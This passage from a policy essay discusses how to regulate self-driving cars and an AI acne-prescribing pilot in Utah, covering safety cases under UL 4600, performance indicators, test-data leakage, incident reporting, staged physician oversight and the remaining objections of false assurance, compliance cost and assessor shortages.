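Yet the record also weakens the case for selling cars before good evidence exists. Waymo reached these results with roughly 3,000 cars, far short of the widespread use that RAND thought necessary for rapid improvement. It drove about 55% of its driverless miles in California, under that state's permit system. The permits may have slowed Waymo, but they did not prevent it from building the best safety record in the industry.

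### Rules that leave the method open

Koopman and Wagner describe a circular problem in which developers can establish how safe a self-driving car is only by putting many of them on the road, but cannot justify doing so until they know how safe it is. Suppose a company records 100 million miles of driving, and there are 100 kinds of hazard that each occur once in that distance on average. The company has a 37% chance of missing any one kind (e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37), so it will probably miss about 37 of them. Together, the missed hazards would occur about once every 2.7 million miles. If one in 20 of those encounters killed someone, the death rate would exceed the average for human drivers.

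They propose releasing on reasonable evidence and then learning quickly from what happens. The developer tests as much as practicable, follows sound engineering practice, monitors near misses as well as crashes, and commits to correcting their causes. A law could require all this without specifying how to train a network, and it would put into practice the National Academies' call for proof before broad use.

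UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in April 2020, shows what the central duty could look like. The maker must present a safety case and have someone independent assess it. The standard lists subjects the case must address but does not set a pass mark for driving or prescribe a type of network. Koopman led the drafting, so his support for the approach is not impartial.

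The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to the claims in the safety case. Suppose a maker claims that its car detects pedestrians in time to stop, and counts late detections per thousand miles. If the count exceeds the limit in the safety case, the claim is no longer supported, even if nobody has been hurt. The maker has to fix the car or withdraw the claim. This keeps an update from invalidating the assessment without anyone noticing.

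A ban on known bad practices is even easier to defend against the objection that it comes too early. Koopman and Wagner give the example of training a network on the data meant for checking its safety. Engineers agree that this is bad practice, even if they disagree about the best way to train a network. Koopman and Wagner also object to developers who use the immaturity of machine learning as an excuse to neglect established practice for ordinary software, or who release a poor version because they can fix it later.

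Test data often leaks into training by honest mistake, so a ban on leakage needs a way to detect it. An assessor could hold the safety test data or inspect the records of which images were used in training. Either would cost a small firm much less than meeting a detailed technical standard.

Compulsory incident reports do not lock in a method either, but regulators have to design them well. The IIHS team had to reduce 1,692 American crash records to 977 separate incidents before it could start, and then read the descriptions by hand. It wants NHTSA to mark one main record for each crash, use the police injury scale, forbid companies from blacking out entire descriptions, and require mileage by month and place. With those changes, an outsider could calculate a company's crash rate as soon as the data appeared.

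### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A regulator can also widen permission in steps rather than choose between a ban and full release. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an October 2026 report in Becker's Hospital Review, describes such a scheme. The state is letting an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system may choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

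| Stage | What the physician does | Highest serious error rate still plausible if no errors appear |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription in advance | About 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews each decision afterwards | About 0.6% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

The last column applies the 3/n rule for 95% confidence. It assumes that the physician notices every serious error (such as a missed allergy), that Nolla does not change the system, and that later patients resemble the first ones. A rate of 0.6%, which may be tolerable for a skin cream, would be far too high for a car's brakes, so a regulator could copy the stages but not the numbers.

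The weekly sample could be a weak safeguard. If the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and the system got 1% of them wrong, the sample would contain an error in only about one week in five. Complaints, side effects and pharmacists' queries would help to catch errors that the sample missed.

The number of patients shows how much experience has been gained, not how well the software has worked. A stricter scheme would loosen the checks only if the error rate stayed below a stated limit and would return to the first stage after a significant change to the software. The pilot's design is useful, but the pilot began in October 2026 and does not yet provide evidence that the design works.

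None of these stages depends on how Nolla trained its system, which largely answers the objection about lock-in. Patients can benefit early, while the physician's checks limit the harm from an undiscovered fault. The state also gets evidence it could not have collected before the first prescription.

### Objections that remain

A safety case, like a certificate, can give false assurance. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that they had missed the key dangers and had generally assumed that the aircraft was safe. An independent adviser had taken part but did not prevent these failures. Letting developers choose their own method makes such failures easier, because a developer who chooses both the claims and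 the evidence can leave out anything unfavourable.

Publication would let outsiders find some of the gaps, and performance indicators would expose claims that fail in use, but neither will reliably reveal a rare hazard before the first accident. A list of known bad practices also helps, because a good argument elsewhere in the safety case cannot make up for them.

The cost of compliance also remains. Even a system as narrow as SMIRK needed a long safety case. A regulator can ask for less where the possible harm is small, but a start-up that makes emergency brakes will face much the same work as a large carmaker. Public test data and shared templates could reduce the cost, but lower standards for small firms would be unfair to the people in front of the car.

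The shortage of assessors may get worse, because judging an open-ended argument takes more skill than checking a list. If a regulator has few people who can do it, makers will have to wait, and the delay will keep safe products out of use just as a premature standard would. Staged permission helps a little, since a short review can be enough for a small trial, leaving the experts more time for the decision to expand it. But it also gives them more decisions to make, one for each stage and each major update.
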